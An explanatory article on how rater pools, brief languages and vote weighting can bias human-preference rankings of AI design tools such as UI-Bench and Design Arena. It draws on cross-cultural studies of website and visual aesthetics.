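# Cultural and language bias in how AI-generated designs are judged

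## How AI-generated designs are scored

AI design tools turn a written request, called a brief or a prompt, into a website, an app screen, a poster or a picture. A brief for a bakery's home page has many acceptable answers and no answer key, so researchers ask people to compare the results. They show a rater two designs for the same brief, record which one the rater picks, and use thousands of these picks to rank the tools. The briefs, the raters and the scoring rule together make up a benchmark.

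Many of these raters work in English, and many of the briefs are in English, but the designs may be for people anywhere. A ranking has a cultural or language bias if it would come out differently if the people who will use the designs made the choices, or if the briefs and questions were in their language. Recorded choices can also be used to train models that make designs, so one group's taste could shape the designs everybody gets. *TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) proposes using its collection of designers' votes for such training.

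### UI-Bench as an example

UI-Bench, which Sam Jung, Agustin Garcinuno and Spencer Mateega released in August 2025, is a typical benchmark of this kind. It compares ten text-to-app tools, which build a website or a small web application from a description. Its ranking is too old to be a good guide to the tools on sale now, but benchmarks from late 2026 still follow most of the steps in its method.

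GPT-5, a language model from OpenAI, wrote the thirty briefs in English. Its instructions, printed in full in the paper, specify six briefs in each of five categories: landing pages, editorial sites and blogs, portfolios, online shops, and local services such as restaurants and clinics. Every brief has a business sector, an action that the visitor should take (book, buy, subscribe), a scenario of 120 to 180 words, and a "brand vibe" of one or two adjectives. The instructions rule out directives about layout, but the vibe can still determine style. One brief, for a fictional programming tool named VectorPilot, specifies a minimal and technical look with "clean typography, disciplined spacing, and terse copy". A rater who prefers the sparser of two VectorPilot pages may simply be judging how well they follow the brief. The instructions contain no field for the country or language of the site's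 audience.

Each of the ten tools built one site per brief, which gave 300 sites. The raters were 194 invited professionals, who made 4,075 pairwise comparisons, about 21 each. In each comparison, a rater had to view two sites in full before picking one, without knowing which tool had built which. Ten tools form 45 pairs, so each pair was compared about 90 times on average, or roughly three times per brief. Ninety comparisons are enough to separate a strong tool from a weak one, but three are far too few to settle which of two particular sites is better.

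The raters chose which project they would deliver to a client, rather than which site they liked. Professionals make this kind of judgement for a living, and the wording discourages votes for pages that are striking but unusable. But it leaves the client undefined, so designers in Chicago and Jakarta will probably each imagine the sort of client who hires designers in their own city. Two raters with the same personal taste could then vote differently because they are predicting the reactions of different clients.

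Jung and colleagues report that the scores clearly separate the ten tools. They leave a comparison with sites by human designers for later work, so the scores rank the tools against one another but don't measure their quality on an absolute scale.

Much of this procedure has become standard, as two benchmarks from the autumn of 2026 show. *FigmaEval* (Huang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven AI models on 84 interface-design tasks in Figma, a program professionals use to draw app and web screens. Professional designers voted in blind comparisons of the results, and the study compared their votes with scores from automated judges, which are multimodal AI models that assess designs in place of people. *Design Anything, Design at Scale* (Ren, Feng and colleagues, 2026) studied whole projects, in which one brief may call for two dozen images, documents and videos. Twelve designers made 1,019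 blind comparisons and chose the set they would hand to the client, almost the same question as in UI-Bench. The briefs were in English, with a reference translation for the designers.

### From choices to scores

A list of choices is not yet a ranking. Tool A may have beaten tool B often while meeting tool C only twice, and a plain count of wins would favour any tool that happened to face weak opponents. The usual remedy is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that turns many pairwise choices into one strength score per system. It gives each system i a positive number p_i and assumes that

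P(i beats j) = p_i / (p_i + p_j).

Suppose tools A, B and C have strengths 6, 3 and 1. Raters should then prefer A to B in 6/9 of comparisons (67%), B to C in 3/4 (75%), and A to C in 6/7 (86%). Researchers work backwards from the votes to find the strengths that make those votes most probable. If A won 60 of its 90 comparisons with B, and B won 45 of its 60 with C, strengths of 6, 3 and 1 fit exactly, and researchers can use them to predict how A would do against C even if nobody compared the two. Only the ratios matter, since strengths of 60, 30 and 10 would give the same percentages.

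Published tables rarely show the raw strengths. Huang and colleagues convert theirs to a scale like chess's Elo ratings, where a 400-point gap means a tenfold ratio of strengths. Their top model, Claude Opus 5.5, scores 1,220 points, and the runner-up, GPT-6 Astra, scores 1,138. Under the formula, designers would be expected to prefer the top model's work about 62% of the time. Ren and colleagues instead report each system's average predicted chance of winning against the other four in the study. The top system's average is 74%. Open voting sites also use the formula, including the site that produces the website scores in Epoch AI's *Text Arena (Coding)*.

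UI-Bench uses a related model, TrueSkill, which Microsoft developed to match players on its Xbox network. TrueSkill describes each system's skill as a bell curve, with a best estimate and a margin of uncertainty, and updates both after every comparison, whereas Bradley-Terry fits one strength per system to all the results.

In their standard form, both methods include a term for each system but none for the rater. In the earlier example, A won 60 of 90 comparisons. All 90 raters might lean mildly towards A, each choosing it two times in three. Or 60 raters might always choose A and 30 always choose B, because the two groups want different things from a page. The formula gives A twice the strength of B in both cases. In the second case, that number doesn't describe any rater's preferences, and it would change if the proportions of the two groups changed.

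### How far raters agree

Researchers can look behind a score by measuring agreement. A common measure is Krippendorff's alpha, which compares the disagreement among raters with the amount that chance alone would produce:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance).

Krippendorff's alpha equals 1 when all raters agree and 0 when they agree no more often than expected by chance. If two options are equally popular, two people choosing at random will disagree half the time. If real raters disagree 40% of the time, alpha is 1 − 0.4/0.5, or 0.2. The measure works with any number of raters and with missing data, which suits benchmarks where each person sees only a small share of the pairs.

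Agreement is low for design. Zhu and colleagues had professional designers rank graphics such as posters, flyers and logos from four image models, and alpha for the rankings of overall preference was about 0.19. The individual votes also show limited agreement, though more than chance would produce. Across all the criteria in the study, the five raters for each pair of images were unanimous on 17% of pairs and split three to two on 47%. If they had voted at random, they would have been unanimous on about 6% and split three to two on about 63%.

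A low alpha shows that raters disagree, but not why. They may be careless, or they may share a weak common taste with a good deal of personal variation. They may also belong to groups that agree internally but disagree with each other, as would be expected if culture divides them. Zhu and colleagues tried to distinguish these cases by counting circular majorities, in which most raters prefer A to B, most prefer B to C, and most prefer C to A. Random rankings would produce a circular majority for about 21% of briefs. The designers' rankings produced one for 6% to 15%, depending on the criterion, and the researchers conclude that their raters do not fall into factions.

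That conclusion looks too strong, because circular majority preferences are a sign of three or more camps. If five raters form two camps, each with a fixed order of preference, the larger camp has at least three members and wins every vote, so the majority's preferences never form a circle, however strongly the camps disagree. The test is evidence against purely random voting, and it makes a mix of many competing tastes less likely. But it could miss a two-way split, and a split between two cultures might take that form.

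### Rater-pool bias

To find such a split, researchers need to know who the raters are. In UI-Bench, Jung and colleagues warn that English-speaking professionals dominate their pool, and that English-only prompts and an English-only interface may under-represent designs for other languages and reading directions. The sign-up form they describe recorded a rater's name, profession and earlier use of AI tools, but not country or language. Researchers therefore cannot divide the 4,075 choices by country or language to test whether the warning is right or how much any bias affected the ranking.

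Huang and colleagues do not say how many designers voted in their study or where they came from. Zhu and colleagues' ten designers lived in the United States, Portugal, Italy, France, Spain, Pakistan, Armenia and Jordan, and all ten worked mainly in English. Most of these countries had only one designer, and one designer's vote cannot show whether a preference is shared within a country or personal. Zhu and colleagues say that their data do not capture variation across cultures and languages.

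A benchmark's rater pool is the people whose judgements are combined into its scores. Its target population is the people whose preferences it is meant to represent. Rater-pool bias is the difference between the score the pool gives and the score the target population would give.

A hypothetical example shows how large such a gap can be. Suppose four-fifths of a pool belong to a group that prefers tool A to tool B 70% of the time, and the remaining fifth belong to a group that prefers A only 30% of the time. The whole pool then prefers A 62% of the time. If the target population is split evenly between the two groups, it prefers A 50% of the time. The bias is 12 percentage points, or about 85 points on the Elo-like scale, which is slightly more than the distance between first and second place in the ranking by Huang and colleagues. Real groups may not differ this much.

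Under this definition, a pool of judges is biased only relative to a target population. English-speaking professionals may represent their peers very well but be a poor substitute for people who shop online in Cairo. Benchmarks seldom name their target population, which makes the bias hard to discuss, let alone measure. UI-Bench's question about a client suggests a target population but doesn't specify whose clients it includes.

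Collecting more votes from the same pool narrows the margin of error around that pool's score but does not remove any bias in it. More careful statistics have the same limit. Ren and colleagues computed their margins of error by redrawing tasks and designers at random from their own data 2,000 times. This indicates how much the scores might change with another dozen similar designers, but not what a different sort of designer would choose.

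The second half of the UI-Bench warning concerns the briefs, and a better pool of raters would not fix that problem. Arabic and Hebrew pages run from right to left, with the layout largely mirrored. Thirty English briefs are unlikely to produce such a page, so a tool that handles them badly would not rank lower for it, even if half the raters read Arabic.

### Preference and accuracy

"Better" can mean two things that call for different raters. The first is aesthetic preference, which is the design a person finds better looking or would rather use. If one version of a news site's home page is packed with headlines and another has a single large photograph, a reader in Seoul and a reader in Stockholm may choose differently, and neither is mistaken. The only way to learn what a population prefers is to ask enough of its members.

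Cultural accuracy is whether an image correctly shows the things, people or customs of a culture. If a brief asks for a traditional Korean wedding and the image shows the bride in a Japanese kimono, the image is wrong, even if it looks good. It is still wrong if most raters approve it because they cannot tell a kimono from a hanbok, the Korean dress. A few raters who know the culture can therefore judge accuracy better than a large number who do not.

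None of the nine criteria that Zhu and colleagues used concerns cultural accuracy, but they do separate style from fidelity to the brief. Five designers judged matters of style, such as colour harmony and mood, and another five judged whether the image did what the brief described. Both groups judged typography, the first as craft and the second by checking that the words in the brief appeared and were correctly spelled. The average correlation between two designers' rankings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, was 0.12 for craft and 0.22 for checking the text. The comparison is rough because the two groups saw different briefs, and even 0.22 is modest, but the result fits the idea that people agree more when there is something to verify.

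Asking raters which project they would deliver to a client combines preference and accuracy in one judgment. A rater who knows Korean dress may reject a picture of a Korean wedding because it shows a Japanese kimono, while a rater who doesn't may choose the same picture for its lighting. The Bradley-Terry model gives both votes equal weight.

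## Who the raters are and how their mix changes a ranking

When every vote counts equally, the group that casts the most votes has the most influence on the ranking. To know whether a design ranking suits Mexico or Japan, a reader would therefore start with the share of votes from each country and in each language. Design Arena and Arena, two of the largest sites where the public votes on AI-made designs, do not publish those shares for their website rankings.

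### What the benchmarks publish about their raters

Design Arena is a public website where anyone can type a request, see what several AI models produce, and vote on the results. It reports millions of users in more than 190 countries, but the votes could be distributed among those countries in almost any way. For example, if a site collected a million votes and 189 countries supplied 100 each, the 190th country would account for 98.1% of the votes. The figures also cover all users, some of whom may never vote.

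Design Arena's *Methodology* page explains how votes become ratings, and its *Our users* page describes a global community of voters and sorts requests for web apps into fourteen types. Neither page gives a breakdown by country or language.

SeekTool's *Design Arena* (2026), an entry in a directory of AI tools, gives one outside estimate of visits to the site by country: India 25%, Algeria 6%, the United States and Brazil about 5% each, and Pakistan 4%. The directory does not explain its method, and visits are not votes, so this is only weak evidence against assuming that most of Design Arena's voters are American or British. Country shares also would not show which languages voters work in, since many people in India work in English.

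Arena is an older voting site, also known as Chatbot Arena and LMArena. In July 2025 it released 140,000 conversations in more than 100 languages, slightly more than half of them in English. These were text chats, so voters compared written answers rather than designs. In *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026) counted votes by language for 23 of the models in that release. They found 26,172 votes on English prompts, 4,842 on Polish, 3,530 on Russian and 2,565 on Chinese. Despite the number of languages in the release, these votes did not reflect the world's population. Polish had nearly twice as many votes as Chinese, although Chinese has more than twenty times as many native speakers.

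For designs, Arena publishes much less about language. Its web-development ranking had 391,241 votes on 90 models by June 19, 2026 (Arena, 2026). Arena sorted more than 250,000 prompts from that ranking by the kind of site or app people wanted, but gave no figures for language or country. In a similar analysis of image prompts, it classed about 43% as photorealistic or cinematic.

Arena appears to record where its web-development votes come from, because researchers have filtered them by country. For *Interaction-as-a-Judge*, Chi, Hsu and colleagues (2026), several of whom work at Arena, assembled 6,858 website comparisons from July 2026 and released 6,390 of them. They excluded votes from the European Union, the United Kingdom, Switzerland, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, as well as votes from unknown countries. They give no reason, but privacy law is a likely one. Because of these exclusions,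 outside researchers cannot use the release to compare European voters with others, and its mix of voters differs from that of the live ranking. Chi and colleagues also dropped ties and kept only voters who had spent between one and ten minutes with the two sites, so the data also leaves out people who vote at a glance.

Benchmarks with small panels usually include more detail about their raters. Zhu and colleagues recruited two groups of five designers through Contra, a network of 1.5 million creative professionals, and paid them about $90 an hour on average. The panel covered eight countries but only one main working language. Because each group had only five designers, replacing one can change a country's share of the votes by 20 percentage points.

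### Votes and voters

A country's share of the voters can also differ from its share of the votes, because one person can cast several votes. In a full session on Design Arena, four models answer the same prompt. The user compares them in two pairs, then compares the two winners and the two losers, and finally casts a tie-breaking vote. Design Arena counts all five votes equally, with "no filtering or editorial adjustment".

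In a full session, five comparisons among four models give each model an average of 2.5 comparisons. Design Arena typically labels a model "preliminary" until it has about 200 comparisons, which 80 full sessions would supply, so a single online community that shares a link could provide most of a new model's votes.

Some people also vote far more often than others. *3D Arena* (2025) reports 123,243 votes from 8,096 users on a site for judging AI-generated 3D objects. The median user voted 8 times and the mean was 15.2. About 62% of users voted ten times or fewer, so together they cast at most about 40% of the votes. Another 3.7%, about 300 people, voted more than 50 times each and cast at least 12%. *3D Arena* presents these figures as a sign of broad participation, which is fair, since no handful of users dominates. But even moderate differences in activity can change how much each country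 counts in a ranking. If a country has a tenth of the users and they vote twice as often as everyone else, they cast about 18% of the votes.

In LMArena's text data, about 70% of votes were the first in their session, but the longest session had 118 votes. When LMArena added the later votes to the first ones, the scores of all the Gemini models fell and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score rose. This may have less to do with voters' tastes than with how the site works, because it carries the winning answer into the next round and some models do better with that kind of context than others. Still, counting every vote instead of one per session can affect the scores.

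### How a change in the mix reverses a ranking

A simple example shows how the mix of voters can decide which of two tools comes first. The percentages are invented. Group E, which might be English-speaking raters, prefers tool A to tool B 60% of the time. Group N, everyone else, prefers A 35% of the time. If group E casts a share s of the votes, A's share of the wins is

w = 0.60s + 0.35(1 − s) = 0.35 + 0.25s.

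Design Arena converts strengths from the Bradley-Terry model into ratings with the rule

rating = 400 × log₁₀(strength).

With only two tools, the ratio of their strengths is w/(1 − w), so A's lead in points is 400 × log₁₀(w/(1 − w)).

| Group E's share of the votes | A's share of the wins | A's lead over B, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 57.5% | +52.5 |
| 75% | 53.75% | +26.1 |
| 60% | 50% | 0 |
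| 50% | 47.5% | −17.4 |
| 25% | 41.25% | −61.4 |

Tool A leads when group E casts 90% of the votes and trails when the two groups cast equal numbers. The order flips when group E's share falls below 60%, even though the tools and the raters' preferences stay the same. This threshold depends on how strongly the groups disagree. If group N preferred A 45% of the time instead of 35%, A would stay ahead until group E's share fell below a third.

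A loses about 70 points between the 90% row and the 50% row. On the January version of LMArena's *WebDev Leaderboard* (2026), only 49 points separated second place from seventh. A ranking with more than two systems is harder to work out by hand because each rating depends on results against many opponents, but a change in the mix of raters can shift those ratings too.

Collecting more votes does not correct a skewed ranking if the mix of raters stays the same. Suppose group E casts 90% of the votes but makes up only half of the target population, and that population as a whole would give A 47.5% of the wins. A sample of 1,000 votes would typically put A's share at 57.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 54.4% to 60.6%. With 100,000 votes, the interval would shrink to about 57.2% to 57.8%. Neither interval contains 47.5%, and the larger sample makes the wrong estimate look more certain.

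Published margins are narrower for models with more votes. On LMArena's January board, a model with 1,647 votes had a margin of 17 points either way, and one with 11,612 votes had a margin of 8. For images, Arena (2026) listed a margin of 6 points for a model with 29,448 votes and 3 points for one with 717,212.

### When the mix does not matter

If group E prefers A to B 60% of the time and group N does so 55% of the time, any mix of the two groups will prefer A between 55% and 60% of the time. The mix can change the size of A's lead but cannot put B ahead. Khalaf and colleagues prove more generally that if a model loses to no opponent in any group, it loses to no opponent in any mixture of those groups. This result concerns direct comparisons, and they also point out that when one system beats every other head to head, the Bradley-Terry model can still rank a different system first.

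A pool of raters can also become much stricter without changing the ranking. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) studied 1.26 million votes that visitors to Chatbot Arena cast between May 2023 and August 2024. They used only models whose versions were fixed, so any change had to come from the voters, their prompts or the site. For the same pair of models, the share of votes saying that both answers were bad rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Individual voters became harsher over time, and people who arrived later were harsher from their first recorded vote. Yet in 2024 the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend, so new voters largely shared the earlier voters' order of preference. The study did not examine whether the newcomers lived in different countries from the earlier voters, so it provides little evidence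 about the effect of culture.

A different mix of raters can reorder a real ranking only if the groups disagree about which system is better. Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026), in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, looked for such disagreement between languages in Arena's text chats. They fitted separate rankings to groups of votes, using about 89,000 votes in 116 languages. The top five models in the overall ranking moved by 5 to 14 places on average across language families. One of them, Grok-4, fell to 52nd and last among speakers of Afro-Asiatic languages, which include Arabic and Hebrew. Moondra and colleagues conclude that the overall ranking hides groups with coherent but conflicting preferences.

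These shifts are probably overstated. The analysis includes groups with as few as 50 votes, which gives each of the 52 models about two comparisons. The Bradley-Terry model handles such sparse data badly, because the best-fitting strength is infinite for a model that wins both comparisons and zero for one that loses both. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) reports that scores fitted to Arena's Persian comparisons alone differed from the scores for all languages together by 355 points on average, and it attributes errors of this size to sparse data. Moondra and colleagues did find that language groups produced more spread-out scores than random groups of votes, which suggests a real effect. But a ranking fitted to 50 votes can match those votes closely regardless of the voters' tastes.

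Khalaf and colleagues used only the four most common languages, which avoids the smallest groups, but each pair of models still received few votes. They picked out the five pairs on which the language groups disagreed most. In four of these, English speakers favoured one model while Chinese, Polish and Russian speakers all favoured the other. The split between Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Opus 4 rests on 54 English votes, 17 Polish, 10 Russian and 5 Chinese. Chance alone could produce many such cases. If two models are evenly matched in all four languages, English speakers will differ from all three other groups about one time in eight, and 23 models form 253 pairs.

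Khalaf and colleagues ran a further test, which makes it unlikely that chance explains all of the differences between language groups. They chose a mix of models to protect whichever language group was worst served, then checked that choice against votes they had set aside. The worst-served group did better than under a choice based on the pooled votes. Language groups on Arena probably do differ in which chat models they prefer, but by less than the most striking figures suggest. Some of that difference may come from how well the models write Polish or Russian, which matters much less for the look of a website.

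### Self-selection

Voters on an open site choose themselves. Anyone who finds Design Arena can take part, whereas UI-Bench gave login codes only to professionals it had vetted. In a launch post published by the start-up investor Y Combinator, Design Arena's founders describe their voters as "live, organic users". This is an advantage because these people often want the thing they ask for and have a reason to look carefully at the result. But the pool consists of people who have heard of the site, enjoy comparing AI models and have time to do so.

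People who vote on open sites such as Design Arena may resemble one another across borders. A Brazilian voter might have tastes closer to those of a software developer in Texas than to those of a pharmacist in Recife. National differences would then be smaller among voters than in the population, and a site could find agreement between countries because it had sampled similar people in each. The opposite error is also possible. If most of one country's voters are students and most of another's are designers, a difference between occupations will look like a difference between cultures.

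Knowing each country's share of the votes would not correct for differences between its voters and the rest of its population. In a hypothetical country, 5% of adults follow AI closely and prefer tool A 60% of the time, while everyone else prefers it 40% of the time. The population as a whole prefers A 41% of the time, but if only the AI enthusiasts vote, the site records 60%. Reweighting the votes by country can give this country its proper influence on the total, but the country's own figure will still be 60%.

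Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, criticise Chatbot Arena for relying on anonymous volunteers. For HUMAINE, their study of text chats, they recruited 23,404 people in the United States and the United Kingdom, set quotas by age, ethnicity and political affiliation, and weighted the results to census figures. The researchers work for Prolific, the company that supplied the participants, so they have a commercial interest in the argument. Their participants are also self-selected, because they signed up with Prolific for paid online studies. But the researchers know each rater's age and background, so they can test whether these affect the ranking, which is impossible with anonymous votes.

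### When one person writes the brief and judges the result

On both Arena and Design Arena, the person who votes has usually written the prompt, which helps when judging designs across languages. Someone who asks in Polish for a dentist's website knows what a Polish dentist's website should contain and can tell whether the text reads naturally. A designer on a panel, working from somebody else's brief, has to guess what the client wanted.

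The drawback is that a difference in votes no longer has a single explanation. Arena finds that model rankings change with the type of request. In one comparison of leading models, GPT-5.5 High was especially strong in games and simulations, while Meta's Muse Spark stood out in brand websites and consumer apps. Suppose people everywhere have the same taste, preferring tool A's games to tool B's 60% of the time and tool A's shop pages 35% of the time. If a share s of the briefs are for games and the rest are for shop pages, A's share of the wins is 0.35 + 0.25s, the same formula as in the example with groups E and N.

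Separate rankings for a country that mostly requests games and a country that mostly requests shops would therefore differ, and readers could easily mistake this for a cultural difference in taste. The ranking could also drift over time as the mix of requests changes. Arena reports that brand sites, data tools and consumer apps are a growing share of its web-development prompts, while games and simulations are a shrinking one.

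Separating taste from the choice of brief requires raters from different groups to judge the same designs for the same brief. Zhu and colleagues did this on a small scale by having five designers judge every brief in their group, which also allowed them to measure agreement. On an open site, only one person judges the designs for most original prompts. If someone else types a similar prompt, the models produce new designs, so the two people don't see the same pair.

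Many voters do not write their own brief. *WebDev Arena* (Vichare, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2025), a report on an early version of Arena's website ranking, found that a large share of votes came from sample prompts on the home screen. The five most common requests, which included a copy of WhatsApp, a copy of the technology forum Hacker News and a game of chess, appeared 16,012 times. Whoever picked the samples had considerable influence over what voters judged, wherever those voters lived.

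That influence had little effect on the order. When Vichare and colleagues removed the duplicates, cutting the data from 103,096 votes to 61,473, the ranking changed only by a few minor swaps. This is good evidence that a ranking can stay stable when its briefs change a lot, but it comes from a period when the leading models were far apart. First place led second by 117 points before the change and 102 after. The 15-point loss was small next to that lead, but it would have reversed the order of several neighbouring models on the January 2026 board.

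### English-speaking panels for English-speaking markets

In principle, raters should come from the population a design is meant for, and many websites are for English speakers. A British garden-furniture shop that delivers only within Britain has no need to know what shoppers in Seoul prefer. Adding Korean raters to a pool of British shoppers would make the ranking less useful to it.

A pool of English speakers does not necessarily match that population, though. Petrova and colleagues' participants all lived in the United States or the United Kingdom, yet they disagreed. In a field of 28 models, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average. The average difference was 1.5 places for political affiliation and 1.3 for ethnicity. Shifts of a single place mean little, since many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable, but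 the largest shifts are harder to dismiss. Magistral Medium, a model from the French company Mistral, ranked second among British participants aged 18 to 34 and tenth among those aged 55 and over. If the garden-furniture shop's customers are mostly retired, a panel of young British people could mislead it about which chatbot those customers would like. Nobody has shown that the age gap is as large for website designs, but there is no good reason to assume that it is zero.

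Occupation may matter as well. A designer who works in English might live in Portugal or Jordan, like members of Zhu and colleagues' panel, and might mostly serve international technology companies. That designer may judge typography very well but still be poor at predicting which designs British gardeners will buy from. Similarly, if the estimate of Design Arena's visitors is roughly right, many of its English-language votes could come from India, and an American company would be wrong to treat them as the opinion of American customers.

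The objection holds when a benchmark names its market, uses raters who resemble the people in it, and presents the result as a ranking for that market alone. It also holds in practice when all the relevant groups rank the tools in the same order, although researchers can only establish that by asking people outside the panel. It fails when a company uses an English-speaking panel's votes to choose a tool for customers in Cairo or São Paulo, or when a benchmark presents those votes as a ranking of design quality in general. Likewise, a worldwide crowd such as the one Rapidata recruits would be a poor substitute for British shoppers if the furniture is sold only in Britain.

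## Evidence that visual taste differs between countries

Most of the evidence that people in different countries like different designs concerns human-made websites, and much of it is more than five years old. National averages differ, but they don't fit the common belief that Asians like busy pages and Westerners like plain ones.

### Ratings of websites from 43 countries

For *Quantifying Visual Preferences Around the World*, Reinecke and Gajos (2014) collected about 2.4 million ratings of 430 website screenshots. The 39,975 volunteers came from 179 countries and took part through LabintheWild, a site that hosts short online experiments. The site did not pay them, but told them how their taste compared with other people's.

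Each volunteer saw 30 screenshots for 500 milliseconds each, enough time to notice colours and layout but not to read much text. They rated each screenshot's visual appeal from 1 to 9, then rated the same 30 again in a new order. Reinecke and Gajos discarded pairs of ratings that differed by more than two points, about 5% of the total.

The comparison between countries excluded anyone who had lived abroad for six months or more or had a parent of another nationality, as well as countries with fewer than 1,000 pairs of ratings. This left 18,448 people in 43 countries. The exclusions make national differences easier to detect, but the results don't describe people with mixed backgrounds, who made up 40% of the original volunteers.

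To compare tastes, the researchers needed numbers that describe a page. They used two scores, for visual complexity and colourfulness, from Reinecke, Yeh and colleagues (2013), in *Predicting Users' First Impressions of Website Aesthetics*. For that study, 184 volunteers rated how colourful websites looked and 122 rated how complex they looked. A program then measured the same screenshots in several ways:

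- It averaged the strength of the colours and counted the pixels close to certain standard colours.
- It cut the page along its blank spaces and counted the blocks of text and the images.
- It divided the page into quarters, then divided those quarters again, until each piece was nearly uniform in colour. A busy page ends up in many more pieces than a plain one.

Reinecke, Yeh and colleagues fitted formulas that predict the human ratings from such measurements, so any new screenshot can be scored without further raters. In the 43-country study, colourfulness runs from 1 to 9 and complexity from 1 to 10.

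Reinecke and Gajos then plotted each country's appeal ratings against page complexity and drew a smooth curve using Lowess, a method that fits each part of the curve mainly to nearby points. Appeal usually rises with complexity and then falls, because people dislike both bare and crowded pages. The top of the curve, or peak appeal, marks the level of complexity that participants from that country liked best. The researchers repeated the calculation on 1,000 random resamples of the data and averaged the peaks. They did the same for colourfulness.

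Volunteers overall found pages most appealing at a complexity of 4.2 and a colourfulness of 6.1. Russians preferred the least complex pages, with a peak of 2.5, while volunteers in Serbia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Mexico and Chile preferred the most complex, with peaks between 4.6 and 4.8. Preferred colourfulness varied more between countries. It ranged from 3.6 to 4.4 in Finland, Russia, France and Germany, and was 6.1 in the United States, 6.9 in Chile and Malaysia, and 7.6 in Macedonia (now North Macedonia).

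Neighbouring countries often had similar tastes. Finns and Russians both liked plain pages, while people in the former Yugoslav countries of Macedonia, Serbia and Bosnia liked colourful ones. Reinecke and Gajos suggest that migration and other exchanges bring tastes closer together. The pattern also makes it less likely that the peaks are mostly noise, since random errors would not make neighbours resemble each other.

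### How much the differences matter

The distance between two countries' peaks does not show how strongly they disagree about a page. Suppose that a country's average rating of a page follows the formula

rating = 5 − k(c − p)²,

where c is the page's colourfulness, p is the level the country likes best, and k is how quickly appeal falls away from that level. One page has a colourfulness of 4 and another has 6. If two countries have peaks at 4 and 6, each prefers the page that matches its own peak, so they rank the pages in opposite orders. But if k is 0.05, each country rates its favourite only 0.2 points higher, and almost any other difference between the pages could outweigh that. If k is 0.3, the gap is 1.2 points.

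Ratings varied fairly little with colourfulness. Across all volunteers, the least colourful 5% of sites scored only about 0.3 standard deviations below sites near the best-rated level of colourfulness, and the most colourful 5% scored about 0.8 below. Two countries can therefore favour very different levels of colourfulness and still give most pages similar ratings. Complexity had a stronger effect, and too much of it lowered ratings more than too little.

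Reinecke and Gajos also tested how well a model could predict individual ratings. Its fixed factors were the page's colourfulness and complexity and the rater's country, age, gender and education. Together these explained 7% of the variation in ratings, and country accounts for only part of that. The model explained 47% when it also allowed for some websites being more appealing than others and some people giving higher ratings than others.

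A small effect on individual ratings can still matter in a benchmark. If one AI tool nearly always produces more colourful pages than another, a mild national preference for or against colour will shift many votes in the same direction, whereas differences in personal taste partly cancel out.

The figures for individual countries are less certain than their decimal places suggest. Americans made up 43% of the country sample, Britons 17%, and people from Hungary, Canada and Romania another 14%. The other 38 countries averaged about 125 people each, and a country could qualify with 1,000 pairs of ratings, or roughly 40 people. The published standard errors for the country peaks are 0.04 points or less, but the researchers calculated them by resampling websites, not people, so the errors don't show how far a peak might move with a different 40 volunteers.

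Education could also distort the comparison. Peak colourfulness fell from 6.9 among people who had not reached high school to 5.0 among those with a doctorate, a gap about as large as the one between the United States and Germany. Reinecke and Gajos do not describe adjusting the country peaks for education. If one country's volunteers were mostly graduates, its people's tastes could seem plainer than they are.

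The instructions were in English, so participants from non-English-speaking countries needed at least some English to take part. As on open voting sites, this self-selection may make countries look more alike than they are. At least 350 of the 430 websites in the study were in English, and only 60 used a different writing system. The study therefore mainly shows how people around the world react to English-language pages, which many of them would also see in a design benchmark.

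The ratings also capture only first impressions, whereas voters on Arena can spend minutes with a pair of websites. They may find that a page that looked attractive for half a second is irritating to use, or that a crowded one is helpful.

### Shapes and colours

In *Visual and Auditory Aesthetic Preferences Across Cultures*, Lee, Van Geert and colleagues (2025) avoided some of these problems by translating the rating scale and using material without words. They recruited 4,835 people who were born in, and still lived in, one of ten countries, including the United States, Mexico, France, Germany, Turkey, Nigeria, India, South Korea and Japan. The participants made 401,403 judgements in separate experiments on rectangles, curved lines, pairs of colours, pairs of notes played together, and pairs played one after the other.

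In each trial, a computer chose two numbers at random, such as the width and height of a rectangle, and the participant rated the result from 1 to 7. With enough random examples, the researchers could map each country's preferences across the whole range. Random selection also meant they did not have to decide in advance which shapes or colours to test, a choice that could have favoured ideas from Western research.

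The visual maps were similar across countries. The average correlation between two countries' preferences was 0.84 for rectangles, 0.77 for curves and 0.84 for colour pairs. People generally liked squares, and in every country they preferred wide rectangles to tall ones. They also liked bluish colours and disliked dark, sandy ones. The golden ratio, a proportion of about 1.618 to 1 that designers have long thought especially beautiful, had no special appeal in any of the ten countries.

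There were exceptions. Japanese participants particularly liked straight lines, which were the least popular kind in France. South Koreans favoured rectangles with proportions of 4:3 and 3:2, which are common in visual media. Countries also disagreed about how far apart two colours should be on the colour wheel, with an average correlation of only 0.46. Only participants in the United States and France favoured colours from opposite sides of the wheel, which traditional colour theory recommends.

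The results for music were different. People in different countries largely agreed on which intervals sound good when two notes are played together (a correlation of 0.78), but not on how high or low the notes should be (0.28 for the whole map). Agreement about melodies was also low, with correlations of 0.25 and 0.38.

A low correlation between countries does not prove a cultural difference. Lee and colleagues also split each country's data in half and compared the halves. The kinds of material with little agreement between countries generally had little agreement within a country too, so some of the apparent disagreement between countries may come from noisy answers or personal taste.

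The high correlations for shapes and colours are compatible with the large range of preferred colourfulness in the website study, because Lee and colleagues changed only the hue of their colours and kept lightness and strength constant. People in Finland and Macedonia could both like blue and still disagree about how vivid a page should be. These experiments also did not vary the amount of text or the number of images, which are central to visual complexity.

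### What designers make and what users like

Researchers can also compare websites from different countries. This is easier than recruiting raters in each country, but it measures the decisions of designers and their clients, which may not match users' taste. Users may visit a site because they need a train ticket, whatever they think of its layout.

*How Much Information?* (Wang, Masuda and colleagues, 2012) compared 365 home pages of governments and universities in China, Japan, South Korea, the United States and Canada. The East Asian pages were longer and had more links and more words. The link counts are easier to compare, because word counts depend on the writing system. Region accounted for 38% of the variation in the number of links on government pages, but only about 3% on university pages. A rule based on government sites would therefore greatly exaggerate the regional difference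 between university sites.

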